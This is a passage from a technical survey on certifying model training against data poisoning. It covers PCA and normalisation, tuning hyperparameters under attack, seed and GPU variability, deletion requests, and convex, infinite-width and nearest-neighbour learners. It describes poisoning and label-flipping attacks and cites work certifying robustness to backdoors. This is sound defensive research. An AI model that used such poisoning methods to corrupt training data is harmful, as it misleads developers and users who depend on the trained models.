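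Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the inputs vary most. In the MNIST experiment with flipped labels, Sosnin and colleagues used it to reduce each image from 784 pixel values to 32 numbers, because interval bounds are loose for problems with many classes. PCA never uses the labels, so flipping them leaves the 32 directions unchanged and the certificate is sound.

The same step would be unsound if the attacker could alter images, because one altered image can rotate the directions slightly and so change the reduced version of all 60,000 images. Removing an image can do the same, so a deletion certificate with fixed directions would cover only retraining that reuses those directions.

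Normalisation also lets one changed sample affect the whole dataset. If a feature lies between 0 and 1 in 10,000 samples, replacing one value can move the mean by up to 0.0001, and subtracting the mean shifts that feature in every sample. A budget of one changed sample does not cover these shifts. The certifier could allow for a small shift in every input, and also for the change in the feature's spread.

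Batch normalisation is harder to handle because it recomputes the mean and spread within each training batch. One changed sample therefore alters the gradients of all the others in its batch, but the certifier's rules for combining gradients treat those other samples as intact.

Class weights can break the assumption of fixed hyperparameters even when an attacker changes only labels. Suppose a developer gives each class a weight inversely proportional to its number of samples. If an attacker relabels 100 of the 6,000 samples in one class, the weight on each of the remaining 5,900 rises by about 1.7%.

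One way to avoid such effects is to prepare the inputs with a model trained on other data. For an experiment on film reviews, Sosnin and colleagues used the language model GPT-2 to turn each review into 768 numbers. They assumed that GPT-2's training data were public and separate from the reviews, in which case the numbers for one review do not depend on any other review.

Early stopping ends training when the validation error no longer improves, so the number of steps depends on the data. In the four-sample run at a rate of 0.5, θ is 0.5 after two steps and 0.625 after four. A developer who compares these two checkpoints against a validation label of 0.51 keeps the earlier one, which assigns class 0.

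One certified run can cover every stopping point, because the certifier has a box after each step and can check the property on each one. This does not work if the learning rate at each step depends on the planned length of training, since each length then requires a different run.

### Retuning under attack

Regularisation adds a penalty for large weights to the loss, and its strength is a hyperparameter that developers often tune. *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when the victim of an attack relearns this strength on the poisoned data.

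The experiments used logistic regression, a linear classifier, on three pairs of classes: handwritten 0s and 8s, trousers and pullovers, and aeroplanes and frogs. Each training set had 5,000 samples, and the attacker replaced up to 1,750 (35%). The victim chose the regularisation strength using 500 trusted validation samples (1,000 for aeroplanes and frogs). The attacker knew everything, including these trusted samples, and adjusted the poisoned inputs to raise the victim's validation error while the victim adjusted the regularisation strength to lower it. Every run started from zero weights and used full batches, so differences in initialisation or data order could not affect the results.

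The learned strength rose with the share of poisoned samples and then levelled off. In a smaller test, with 16 clean points per class, a single poisoned point changed the strength considerably, and the strength was greatest when that point was where it could do the most damage.

The fixed-hyperparameter assumption is therefore false for this pipeline, even though the validation set is trusted. Relearning the regularisation strength nevertheless helped the victim. Attacks sharply raised the test error when there was no regularisation, and also when the strength was chosen by cross-validation on clean data and then fixed. A very large fixed strength limited the damage but made the classifier less accurate without an attack. With a relearned strength, the classifier was about as accurate on clean data as one without regularisation, and about as accurate under heavy poisoning as one with the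 large fixed strength.

Choosing the strength on clean data and then freezing it satisfies the fixed-hyperparameter assumption, but it left the classifier very vulnerable in these tests. A certificate for fixed hyperparameters therefore gives no bound on tuned training in either direction. In the four-sample example, tuning broke a property that held at the fixed rate, but here it led to less damage than a fixed setting.

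The results come from particular attacks and do not prove that retuning is safe. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues search for attacks by following gradients, which may miss the most damaging one. The victim also needs trusted validation data. Cross-validation repeatedly splits one dataset into training and validation parts, so if that dataset is poisoned, both parts contain poisoned samples in every split.

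More trusted data did not always help, because the attacker could use them too. When the regularisation strength was relearned, smaller validation sets gave lower test error on digits and clothing but higher test error on aeroplanes and frogs.

The group also examined feature selection by ranking input features by the size of their weights and comparing the top features before and after poisoning, for example the top 20, 40 or 80 of 784 pixels for the digits. After correcting for chance overlap, they found that agreement fell as poisoning increased and was lower without regularisation. The attack was not designed to change the ranking. An attack would therefore change the inputs to a second model trained on only the selected features.

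### Certifying the tuning procedure

If the developer chooses from a list of k settings, the certifier can run once for each setting and check the property on every final box. The deployed model is in one of these boxes, so if the property holds on all of them, it holds for the deployed model under any selection rule, even if the choice depends on the data or the attacker picks the setting from the list.

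If one label can change by up to 0.2, θ lies between 0.341 and 0.441 at a learning rate of 0.25, and between 0.525 and 0.725 at a rate of 0.5. Class 1 does not hold at 0.25, so the certifier cannot certify it when the developer chooses between these two rates. If the developer had chosen between 0.5 and 0.75 instead, θ would lie between 0.647 and 0.947 at 0.75, and class 1 would hold at both rates.

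Running the certifier k times is often practical. Sosnin and colleagues (2024) report that a training step on the household electricity data took 0.25 seconds with bounds and 0.12 without. At that speed, a run of about 200 steps with bounds takes less than a minute, and 20 settings take about 17 minutes. The slowdown was greater for the retina scans, where a step took 0.96 seconds with bounds and 0.10 without. Tuning several hyperparameters together multiplies the number of runs, so trying every combination of five values for each of four hyperparameters takes 625 runs.

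A greater drawback is that the worst setting on the list determines whether the certificate holds. Search lists often include values that turn out to be useless, and one useless model can break the certificate. The certifier may ignore such a setting if it can prove that no permitted dataset would make the developer choose it.

To prove this, the certifier bounds the validation error of each candidate setting over all permitted datasets. If the highest possible error at one setting is below the lowest possible error at every other, the developer always chooses that setting, and a certificate for that setting covers the tuned pipeline. Suppose the validation label in the example is trusted and equals 0.7. The squared error is at most 0.031 at a rate of 0.5 and at least 0.067 at a rate of 0.25. The developer therefore always chooses 0.5, and class 1 is certified.

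Comparing separate error bounds can be inconclusive even when the choice is safe. If the validation label can be anything from 0.65 to 0.75, the highest error at a rate of 0.5 is 0.051 and the lowest at 0.25 is 0.044. These bounds overlap even though 0.5 has the lower error in every case, because the first assumes a validation label of 0.75 and the second a label of 0.65. The developer scores both candidates on the same label, so bounding the difference between the two errors directly would avoid this.

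Plain interval arithmetic makes the problem much worse. It puts θ between −0.19 and 1.44 at a rate of 0.5, and between 0.10 and 0.68 at 0.25. The first range contains the second, so one could not prove that the developer always chooses 0.5, whatever the validation label.

A developer can also make the choice itself more stable by keeping a default setting unless another beats it by a stated margin. With a trusted validation label of 0.51 and a default rate of 0.5, a margin of 0.05 in squared error rules out a switch under any permitted change to the training labels. But the developer may miss real improvements smaller than the margin.

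For a continuous hyperparameter such as the learning rate, the certifier can use an interval instead of a list. It multiplies the learning-rate interval by the gradient interval when it updates the box. The table shows the effect for rates from 0.25 to 0.5 on unchanged data.

| How the rate can vary | Range of θ |
|---|---|
| One unknown rate for the whole run | 0.391 to 0.625 |
| A different rate at each step | 0.344 to 0.688 |
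| Plain interval arithmetic | 0.141 to 0.938 |

Interval arithmetic does not track the dependence between θ and its gradient, or the fact that every step uses the same learning rate. Its bounds therefore also cover runs in which the rate changes from step to step. This is useful if the program lowers the rate whenever the validation error stops improving, since that schedule also depends on the data, but otherwise it only loosens the bounds.

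The certifier can reduce the looseness by dividing the range into pieces. This takes far less computation for a learning rate than for the starting parameters, because the rate is a single number and ten pieces need only ten runs. Dividing the range does not remove any looseness from changed data. Intervals also do not suit whole-number choices such as the batch size, for which the certifier still needs a list of values.

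An exact program could encode the tuning procedure. It would contain a copy of the training run for each of the k settings, the validation errors, and a constraint that the chosen setting has the lowest error. This would lose no tightness if the solver finished, but the program would be about k times as large, and a single run of a ten-parameter model took 54 minutes.

### The privacy cost of tuning

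Differential privacy researchers have studied a similar problem. In its simplest form, differential privacy guarantees that changing one person's record changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. If a developer trains k candidates with this guarantee and releases the best, the basic accounting rule adds up the ε values of the runs, which gives a weaker guarantee of kε.

Liu and Talwar (2019), in *Private Selection from Private Candidates*, showed that a random number of runs can reduce this cost to 3ε. Each run draws a setting at random, then trains and scores a model privately. After each run, the procedure stops with probability γ and releases the best candidate so far. Suppose a single run produces outcome x with probability p and a better-scoring outcome with probability F. If ties are negligible, the procedure releases x with probability

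γp / (γ + (1 − γ)F)².

Changing one record changes p and F by a factor of at most e^ε each. The numerator can therefore contribute a factor of e^ε and the squared denominator a factor of e^(2ε), for a total of e^(3ε). With ε = 1 and an average of 50 runs, the guarantee is 3ε = 3, whereas adding up ε over 50 runs gives 50.

Papernot and Steinke (2022) extended this analysis in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Rényi Differential Privacy*, using a variant of the definition that suits noisy gradient descent. They also showed that hyperparameters tuned with non-private runs can leak private information.

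Tuning weakens the privacy guarantee only modestly because every private run contains random noise. Changing one record can only shift the probability that a setting is chosen. Ordinary tuning has no such noise, so a tiny change in the data can switch the chosen setting with certainty, as in the four-sample example.

### Choosing hyperparameters to get a certificate

The need for a certificate can also influence the choice of hyperparameters, because some settings give much tighter bounds than others. Sosnin and colleagues tested this on the household electricity data. Their standard network had one hidden layer of 50 neurons, and they trained it for one epoch with a batch size of 10,000 and a learning rate of 0.02. To compare hyperparameters, they assumed an attacker who could change 100 samples by up to 0.01 in each input.

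Larger batches gave tighter bounds on the model's error. Batch sizes ranged from 100 to 10,000 samples, while the budget stayed at 100 changed samples per batch. With batches of 100, the certifier therefore allows for changes to all two million samples in the epoch. With batches of 10,000, it allows for changes to about 20,000. The number of steps also falls from about 20,000 to about 200, so the box has less opportunity to grow. Because the total allowance and the number of steps both fall, the comparison does not isolate how well large-batch training itself resists a given set of poisoned samples.

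Between 0.005 and 0.02, higher learning rates made the model learn faster but also loosened the bounds faster. After the same number of steps, a lower rate therefore gives tighter bounds, but for a model that has learned less.

In the one-parameter model, four steps at a learning rate of 0.5 make as much progress as 276 steps at 0.01. If labels can move by 0.2, plain interval arithmetic gives a radius of 0.81 after the four steps and 2.9 after the 276. For the same progress, a few large steps therefore give tighter bounds in this model, provided that training remains stable.

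Wider and deeper networks had looser bounds. Sosnin and colleagues also compared plain intervals with CROWN, which uses linear bounds, on networks of different sizes. CROWN gave narrower parameter ranges for deeper networks, while plain intervals sometimes did better for shallow, wide ones. In their other experiments, they computed both at every step and kept the tighter bound for each parameter.

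These preferences led to unusual training settings. Sosnin and colleagues (2025) list ten configurations, five of which use the whole dataset in every batch and take three to ten steps. The three-step MNIST run starts at a learning rate of 5. This can work for a linear classifier on 32 features, but a deep network would normally still be inaccurate after so few steps.

In the retina experiment, changing the clipping level κ could raise certified accuracy, but it made the model less accurate on unpoisoned data. Sosnin and colleagues attribute the gain to increasing κ. This is surprising, because their replacement rule lets each new sample contribute up to κ, so a smaller κ tightens the bound on any single step. They may have meant stronger clipping, which corresponds to a smaller κ.

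A developer who tries several batch sizes and keeps the one with the best certificate is also tuning on the data. The same search might have selected another batch size on a changed dataset. The certificate remains correct for retraining with the chosen size, but it does not cover repeating the search. Running the search on separate trusted data would solve this. Certifying every candidate batch size would also work, but the certificate would then have to hold for the smallest batches, where the bounds are loosest.

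## How far repeated training runs differ

A certificate for one set of run settings doesn't cover the variation that other settings would cause. Researchers have measured the variation caused by random draws by training a model many times on the same data with the same hyperparameters. Average accuracy usually changes little from run to run, but individual predictions change much more.

### Changing only the seed

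Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 seeds. Accuracy averaged 90.02%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 percentage points and a range of 89.01% to 90.83%. In longer runs, the spread stopped narrowing once accuracy had levelled off. Picard also trained three pretrained models 50 times each on the much larger ImageNet dataset, and the best and worst runs of a model differed by about half a percentage point. All runs of a model started with the same weights except in the last layer.

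Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 for each of several training lengths. The standard deviation was 0.15 points after 64 epochs but 0.56 after four. Interval certifiers need short runs to give useful bounds, so they work best where seeds affect accuracy most. (The linear models in some certified experiments may be less sensitive than Jordan's networks.)

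Fine-tuned language models can vary far more. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT, which has 340 million parameters, on four text classification tasks. Only the final layer, 0.0006% of the parameters, started from random values. They ran every combination of initialisation seed and data-order seed, 2,100 runs in total. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.9 points on RTE, a task with 2,500 training samples that tests whether one sentence follows from another. On SST, which has 67,000 samples from film reviews, the standard deviation was 0.28 points. The difference is partly because some runs on the small datasets diverged and did little better than always guessing the most common label.

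*On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (2024) reports standard deviations of 0.57 to 3.22 F1 points for RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, across seven datasets with few labels. Some of that spread comes from the choice of which samples to label, which changes the data rather than the run settings. BERT and RoBERTa are both small by current standards, so these figures may not apply to large models that generate text.

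The seed can also determine whether training works. *Where Does Randomness Matter in Neural Cellular Automata?* (2026) studies small networks that grow a picture on a grid, where each cell updates based on its neighbours. With synchronous training, three of ten runs (five seeds for each of two pictures) passed the quality test and six ended with a dead pattern, while all ten passed with asynchronous training. These are too few runs to estimate failure rates precisely.

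Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, also counted how often two runs gave different predictions. The table shows their results alongside the others.

| Experiment | Runs | Standard deviation between runs | Predictions that differ between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan, CIFAR-10 | 60,000 | 0.15 points | 5.2% (in runs of 128 epochs) |
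| Picard, CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 0.23 points | – |
| Summers and Dinneen, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 0.26 points | 10.7% |
| Summers and Dinneen, ImageNet | 20 | 0.10 points | 20.7% |
| Summers and Dinneen, MNIST | 100 | 0.05 points | 0.56% |
| Summers and Dinneen, next-word prediction | 100 | 0.18 (perplexity) | 17.4% |
| Dodge and colleagues, BERT on RTE | 625 | 6.9 points | – |
| Dodge and colleagues, BERT on SST | 225 | 0.28 points | – |

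On ImageNet, accuracy hardly moved, yet two runs disagreed on a fifth of the test images.

### Stable averages, unstable predictions

Two runs can have nearly the same accuracy but disagree on many samples, because their errors on different samples largely cancel out in the total. Suppose a test set has 10,000 samples in two classes. Every run gets 9,000 of them right, and each run gets each of the other 1,000 right with probability ½, independently. Average accuracy is 95%. The number of correct answers has a standard deviation of √(1,000 · ¼) ≈ 16, or 0.16 percentage points of accuracy. Two runs disagree on about 500 samples, or 5% of the test set.

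Jordan found that real networks behave much like this. If εᵢ is the share of runs that get sample i wrong, and errors on different samples are independent, the variance of test accuracy over n samples is

(1/n²) · Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ).

For the 64-epoch runs, this formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the measured value was 0.149. Of the 60,000 networks, 36.2% classified one CIFAR-10 test image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If these outcomes were independent, 21.97% of the networks would classify both images correctly, and 21.83% did.

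A seed that scores unusually well on one test set usually keeps little of that advantage on similar new images. When Jordan split the test images into two halves, the best quarter of runs on one half were only 0.02 percentage points more accurate than average on the other. Runs differ more on data unlike the training set. Among 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, the estimated standard deviation in underlying accuracy was 0.034 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 on sketches.

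Pointwise certificates concern single predictions, so the disagreement rate in the last column of the table matters more for them than the standard deviation. A developer can estimate the disagreement rate from the error rate. With two classes, if a share q of runs assigns class 1 to a group of inputs, and a share q of those inputs belongs to class 1, then a random run errs on such an input with probability 2q(1 − q), and two random runs disagree with the same probability. Jordan gives a short proof for any number of classes, following Jiang and colleagues (2021). The rule is only approximate in practice. The CIFAR-10 models of Summers and Dinneen had an error rate of 10.0% and disagreed on 10.7% of images, but on ImageNet the figures were 28.1% and 20.7%.

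Predictions that a certifier can prove stable against changed data are probably also less likely to change with the seed, since both kinds of stability are more common for inputs far from the decision boundary. The certificate does not prove this, and certified predictions can still change with the seed. If 95% of predictions are certified stable and a new seed changes 10.7% of all predictions, at least 5.7% of all predictions are both certified and changed, because only 5% are uncertified.

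### A one-bit change is enough

Summers and Dinneen trained 100 networks on CIFAR-10 for each source of randomness, varying that source and fixing the others. They also tried the smallest possible change, moving one randomly chosen initial weight to the next number the computer can represent.

| What varied | Standard deviation of accuracy | Predictions that differ |
|---|---|---|
| Initialisation | 0.23 points | 10.7% |
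| Data order | 0.25 points | 10.6% |
| Random image alterations | 0.23 points | 10.7% |
| Low-level GPU operations | 0.22 points | 10.5% |
| All of these | 0.26 points | 10.7% |
| One bit of one starting weight | 0.21 points | 10.6% |

The effects of the sources of variation are not additive, because training amplifies any small difference until the models differ about as much as two unrelated runs. Fixing the initialisation but reshuffling the data therefore makes training almost no more reproducible. Dodge and colleagues found the same for BERT, where fixing the initialisation seed reduced the standard deviation on RTE only from 6.9 to 6.6 points, and fixing the data order instead reduced it to 6.7.

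Results from other experiments conflict on which source matters most. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) found that a fixed initialisation usually reduced the number of changed predictions, while a fixed data order alone did not. Jordan's results suggest that training length explains part of the conflict. In four-epoch runs, varying only the initialisation gave a standard deviation of 0.38 points, compared with 0.45 when everything varied. After 64 epochs, this difference had disappeared.

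This instability also limits what any certifier can prove about data changes. Summers and Dinneen argue that any change to the weights, however small, causes at least this much variability. They did not test deleted or altered records, but such a change normally moves the weights by more than one bit. In a long run of an unstable network, deleting one record may therefore change about as many predictions as a new seed would, even with all run settings fixed. Even an exact certifier could not certify those predictions, because they really are unstable.

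After one-bit changes, linear models stayed close together throughout training and ended with identical test predictions. Adding a single fully connected hidden layer raised the standard deviation of accuracy from 0 to 0.28 points.

### Why the same seed can give a different model

Since a one-bit difference is enough to make two runs differ, a run is repeatable only if every arithmetic operation gives exactly the same result. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each operation, so the order of additions can change the result. Near 100 million, for example, standard 32-bit floating-point numbers are eight apart. Adding 1 to 100 million therefore gives 100 million again, and subtracting 100 million then leaves 0. Subtracting 100 million first and then adding 1 gives 1.

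A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum among many threads and may combine the partial sums in whatever order the threads finish, which can differ each time the program runs. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019), a standard test of training speed, names two further causes of variation between runs: software that picks algorithms by timing them, and large distributed systems whose machines send updates asynchronously. For MiniGo, a benchmark based on the game of Go, the number of epochs needed to reach a target quality varied considerably even with a fixed seed.

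In *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (2020), Morin and Willetts fixed the seeds for initialisation and batching, confirmed that both were identical, and still got different trained models. They compared 50 models trained with the same and with different seeds, and according to *Engineering the Neural Automatic Passenger Counter* (2022), the GPU alone accounted for about 74% of the variation in test accuracy. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* reports that GPU runs had different weights within 100 steps, even with everything else held constant.

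On such hardware, the result of training depends on the order of additions, which nobody chooses or records, as well as on the dataset and the run settings.

### Making a run repeatable

Deterministic kernels remove this variation on a given machine. A kernel is a low-level routine for an operation such as matrix multiplication, and a deterministic one always adds in the same order. Summers and Dinneen put the slowdown at around 15% for cuDNN, a widely used library of GPU routines, though it varies with the network and the processor. The random behaviour of nondeterministic kernels has no seed, so a developer can switch it off but cannot replay it. Jordan's training program has separate seeds for initialisation, data order and image alterations, and it produces the same network every time all three are fixed.

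A different GPU model or software version may add in another order even in deterministic mode. A developer who wants to repeat a certified run later should therefore keep:

- the starting parameters and the index set of every batch
- all hyperparameters, including the clipping level and any values computed from the data
- the random draws for image alterations and for dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, if the run uses either
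- the software versions, the kernel settings, and the type and number of processors.

Saving the index sets is safer than saving only the seed, because deleting a record can make the same seed produce a different order. At four bytes per position, the index sets for 100 epochs on 60,000 samples take only 24 megabytes.

An outsider may also want proof that the deployed model came from the certified run. In verifiable training, the trainer publishes a fingerprint of the parameters at regular intervals. An auditor loads a saved state, repeats the next stretch of training and compares fingerprints. Changing one bit of the parameters completely changes the fingerprint, so an honest trainer who used a different type of GPU from the auditor's would fail the check.

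Researchers have proposed controlling this error by computing in high precision and rounding to lower precision after each operation. Two machines that get 0.1234999 and 0.1234998 both round to 0.12. If they get 0.1249999 and 0.1250001, one rounds to 0.12 and the other to 0.13, so the trainer logs which way it rounded in such borderline cases and the auditor follows the log. This makes the two runs identical but requires extra computation and storage.

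### Rounding in the certifier

The certifier's own rounding is a separate problem. If it rounds a lower limit up or an upper limit down, the box can be slightly too small and miss a reachable value. FullCert has this flaw because PyTorch does not support sound floating-point arithmetic. Lorenz and colleagues consider the effect negligible, citing earlier certifiers with the same limitation. However, those certify finished models, so their rounding errors build up over only one forward pass.

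Rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up would account for the certifier's own rounding errors, but the resulting box would still describe training in exact arithmetic. The GPU that trains the model also makes rounding errors, which could push the model's parameters outside the box. If the certifier also widened the box at each step by the largest rounding error that any order of additions could cause, the certificate would hold on nondeterministic hardware too.

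This works well only for short runs. In the one-parameter model, if rounding can move θ by up to 10⁻⁷ per step, plain interval arithmetic adds less than 10⁻⁶ to the radius over four steps at a learning rate of 0.5. Over 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, it adds 0.21, which is more than the margin of 0.125 in the four-sample example, although rounding could move θ by at most 10⁻⁵ over those steps.

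### Deletion requests and retraining

Sosnin and colleagues propose keeping a certified model online during deletion requests. They contrast this with systems such as SISA, which train an ensemble on separate parts of the data and take the affected member offline for partial retraining.

Suppose a developer certifies a classifier for the removal of up to 50 records, and ten people then ask for their records to be deleted, one each. For every certified query, the model already gives the answer it would have given if the same training run had left out those ten records. Whether a retrained model also gives those answers depends on how the developer retrains.

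| Developer's choice after ten deletions | What the certificate for 50 removals still covers |
|---|---|
| Keep the old model online | Certified answers match those of the original run without the ten records |
| Replay the run without the ten records, with identical arithmetic | The same answers, and up to 40 further deletions |
| Replay it on nondeterministic hardware | Nothing strictly, unless the bounds allow for rounding |
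| Retrain with a new seed | Nothing about the new model |

The replay keeps an allowance of 40 because the original box already covers removing ten records and then 40 more. After retraining with a new seed, the developer needs a new certificate. The measurements above suggest that perhaps 5% to 20% of answers on a hard image task would change, which could include answers to people who never asked for deletion.

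Retraining with a new seed does not invalidate the certificate for the old model's answers. That may be enough for a developer who only needs to show that those answers did not depend on the deleted records, but not for one who has told customers that their results will stay the same after retraining.

When an unstable network is trained for a long time, many queries may have no certificate, and the developer would have to withhold those answers or retrain immediately. The certificate covers only the predicted class, so a service that also returns confidence scores could still reveal something about a deleted record. Sharing the old weights could do so too, because they still depend on the deleted records.

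## Learners whose result does not depend on the run

Some learners give the same model whatever the data order or starting point, so a certificate for them covers every shuffle and seed. For ensembles trained on separate parts of the data, order and starting point matter to the certificate only in the parts that contain no changed data.

| Learner | Data order | Initialisation | What the developer must still fix |
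|---|---|---|---|
| Convex loss, trained to its optimum | No effect | No effect | Regularisation strength, input features |
| Infinitely wide network, trained to its optimum | No effect | No effect | Regularisation constant, architecture |
| Nearest neighbours | No effect | Not needed | Number of neighbours, distance measure |
| Ensemble with one model per part of the data | Matters only in untouched parts | Matters only in untouched parts | Rule for splitting the data, training settings |

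### A single optimum

Suppose a developer trains a model by minimising

F_D(θ) = (1/N) · Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ) + (λ/2) · ‖θ‖²,

where ‖θ‖ is the length of the parameter vector and λ is the regularisation strength. If ℓ is convex in θ, as it is for linear and logistic regression, the penalty makes F_D strongly convex: in every direction it curves upwards at least as much as a parabola with curvature λ. Such a function has exactly one minimum. Any training run that reaches it returns the same model, whichever order it used and wherever it started.

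The same curvature limits how far changed data can move the minimum. Let θ* be the optimum on D and θ′ the optimum on D′. Strong convexity implies

λ · ‖θ* − θ′‖² ≤ (∇F_D′(θ*) − ∇F_D′(θ′)) · (θ* − θ′).

The gradient of F_D′ is zero at its own optimum θ′, and the product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths. Dividing by λ · ‖θ* − θ′‖ gives

‖θ* − θ′‖ ≤ ‖∇F_D′(θ*)‖ / λ.

The gradient of F_D is zero at θ*, so the numerator is the amount by which the new data change the gradient there, and the bound is that change divided by the curvature. If n of the N samples are replaced and no sample's gradient has norm greater than G, the numerator is at most 2nG/N.

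For logistic regression on inputs of length at most 1, G is 1. With λ = 0.01, replacing 10 of 10,000 samples moves the parameters and the score of any test input by at most 0.2. A prediction with a margin above 0.2 is therefore stable for every data order and initialisation. This bound does not depend on the number of training steps, whereas an interval bound widens with each step.

If the four-sample model trains to its optimum without a penalty, θ is the average label, 0.5, which is exactly the class threshold. A penalty of strength λ lowers θ to 0.5/(1 + λ), and changing one label by 0.2 moves it by 0.05/(1 + λ). The model is therefore certain to assign class 0 if λ is at least 0.1, but a changed label can flip the class if λ is smaller. Because the result depends on λ, λ remains a fixed hyperparameter. A developer who tunes it on untrusted data needs one of the tuning certificates described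 earlier, and Carnerero-Cano and colleagues found that poisoning changes the tuned strength.

The argument also requires training to reach the optimum, which many passes over the data do not ensure. With batches of one, a constant learning rate of 0.5 and no penalty, repeated passes over the four samples make θ at the end of each pass converge to 0.667 in the original order and to 0.2 in the order 1, 1, 0, 0, whatever the starting point. Full batches avoid this dependence on order, as does a learning rate that falls towards zero at a suitable speed.

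A run that stops slightly early can still have a guarantee if the developer checks the gradient. By the same inequality, a model at which the gradient has length r lies within r/λ of the optimum. Two runs that both stop below r therefore differ by at most

(change in the gradient + 2r) / λ.

In the logistic regression example, stopping at r = 0.001 raises the bound from 0.2 to 0.4. Stopping after a fixed number of steps gives no such limit on r.

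The argument fails for networks with hidden layers. Swapping hidden units gives several minima, the loss curves downwards in places, and different starting values can lead to models that disagree on test inputs. A large enough λ could cancel the downward curvature in a bounded region, but it would usually ruin the model. A workable compromise is to freeze the earlier layers and train only a linear last layer, as Sosnin and colleagues did with the retina scans. They trained for two epochs. Training to the optimum of a penalised loss would have removed the need to assume a fixed data order and fixed starting values for the last layer, although the frozen layers would still have to stay the same.

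### Deleting records and enclosing all possible models

Guo and colleagues (2020) used strong convexity for unlearning in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*. After a deletion, the developer takes one Newton step instead of retraining, dividing the gradient on the remaining data by the curvature. With squared loss, this step reaches the new optimum exactly. For example, when the first of the four labels is deleted, it moves θ from 0.5 to 2/3, the average of the other three.

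For logistic regression, the step leaves a small gradient. Guo and colleagues bound its length and mask it by adding a random linear term to the loss before training. The guarantee is statistical, similar to differential privacy, in that an observer can hardly distinguish the updated model from a retrained one. The result therefore depends on the random draw of the linear term, though not on data order or initialisation.

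Sosnin and colleagues object that certificates of this kind bound a distance between parameters, which does not directly give a guarantee about predictions. For linear models this is easy to fix, because the distance times the length of the test input bounds the change in the score. They also object that such approximations can be inaccurate for non-convex models, which is harder to answer.

Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Uncertain Data*, enclose all the optimal linear models that an uncertain dataset allows. They run gradient descent on zonotopes, which describe each uncertain number as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns between −1 and 1. If each label in the four-sample run can move by up to 0.2, the result is 0.625 + 0.0125e₁ + 0.025e₂ + 0.05e₃ + 0.1e₄, where e₁ to e₄ are the unknowns. This gives the exact radius of 0.1875, while plain interval arithmetic gives 0.8125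 because it treats θ and its gradient as independent.

Zhu and colleagues look for a set that another step of gradient descent leaves unchanged. This fixed point contains every optimal model, so the result does not depend on the number of steps either. Uncertain inputs lead to products of unknowns, which a zonotope can only over-approximate, so the set may still be too large.

### Infinitely wide networks

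There is one limit in which a neural network also has a convex training problem. As its layers become wider, with suitably scaled random starting weights, each weight needs to move less during training. In the limit, the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features. Its training then depends on the data through the neural tangent kernel, a number for every pair of samples i and j:

Qᵢⱼ = average over random initialisations of ∇f(i) · ∇f(j),

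where ∇f(i) is the gradient of the network's output on sample i with respect to its parameters. No particular starting point appears in this average.

*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) uses this limit to certify training against flipped labels. The attacker may change a fraction ε of the labels but not the inputs. The experiments use graph neural networks, which classify each node of a graph, such as a member of a social group, from its own features and those of its neighbours.

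With a suitable loss, the infinitely wide network is equivalent to a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that gives each training sample a weight αᵢ between 0 and a constant C. For two classes labelled −1 and 1, its prediction for node t is the sign of

Σ yᵢ · αᵢ · Q_ti.

The attacker chooses the labels y, and training then sets the weights α. Because the training problem is convex, the certifier can replace training with the conditions that hold exactly at the optimum. These conditions contain products, but linear inequalities can exactly express the product of a label and a bounded number. The result is a mixed-integer program with three binary variables per labelled sample.

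The program contains no training steps, so its size does not depend on the length of training or the width of the network. For 100 labelled samples, it has 300 such variables, plus 10,000 continuous ones for pairs of samples. By contrast, the exact program for a single gradient-descent run needs new variables for every neuron, sample and step.

Several sets of weights α can be optimal for the same labels, and Sabanayagam and colleagues include all of them in the solver's search. All optimal α give the same scores, and therefore the same prediction, because the underlying problem has a penalty like the one with λ above.

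They also certify whole test sets at once. The victim trains on only one poisoned dataset, so the attacker must use the same label flips against every test point. On Karate Club, a small social network, one flipped label was enough to cut the accuracy of a standard graph network by 50%. Replacing its ReLU functions with the identity made it much more robust. The most robust architectures varied between datasets, and for most architectures the worst-case damage levelled off over a middle range of budgets. Incomplete certificates could not support such comparisons, because a difference between two architectures might only reflect looser bounds for one of them.

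An earlier paper by the same group, *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024), certifies robustness against altered node features, including backdoors. It uses the same kernel, but its certificates are incomplete and cover only one test node at a time.

Real networks have finite width. If w is the width of the narrowest layer, the network's output differs from the SVM's by at most a constant times

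ln(w)/√w,

with a probability of failure that shrinks exponentially in w. Going from 1,000 to a million units reduces this expression from 0.22 to 0.014. The probability refers to the draw of the starting weights, so initialisation returns as a small risk. If the SVM's margin is smaller than the gap, a certificate for the SVM may be false for the network. Sosnin and colleagues make the related criticism that these guarantees are deterministic only at infinite width, and that they cover fewer kinds of attack than Abstract Gradient Training.

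A developer can close the gap by deploying the SVM itself, since the label-flipping program is exact for any kernel. But the SVM's kernel fixes its features, so it does not learn them from the data as an ordinary network does. The developer still has to choose the constant C and everything that defines the kernel, such as depth and activation function, without the attacker's influence.

### Nearest neighbours and decision trees

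A nearest-neighbour classifier stores the training samples, finds the k samples closest to a test input and returns their most common label. It has no training run, and with a fixed rule for ties, its answer depends only on the set of stored samples.

This leads to a certificate by counting votes. Replacing one training sample changes at most one member of the neighbourhood. At worst, a vote for the winning class becomes a vote for the runner-up, which reduces the winner's lead by two. The prediction is therefore stable against n replacements if the lead exceeds 2n. With 50 neighbours and a vote of 40 to 10, the lead is 30, so the prediction is stable against 14 replacements.

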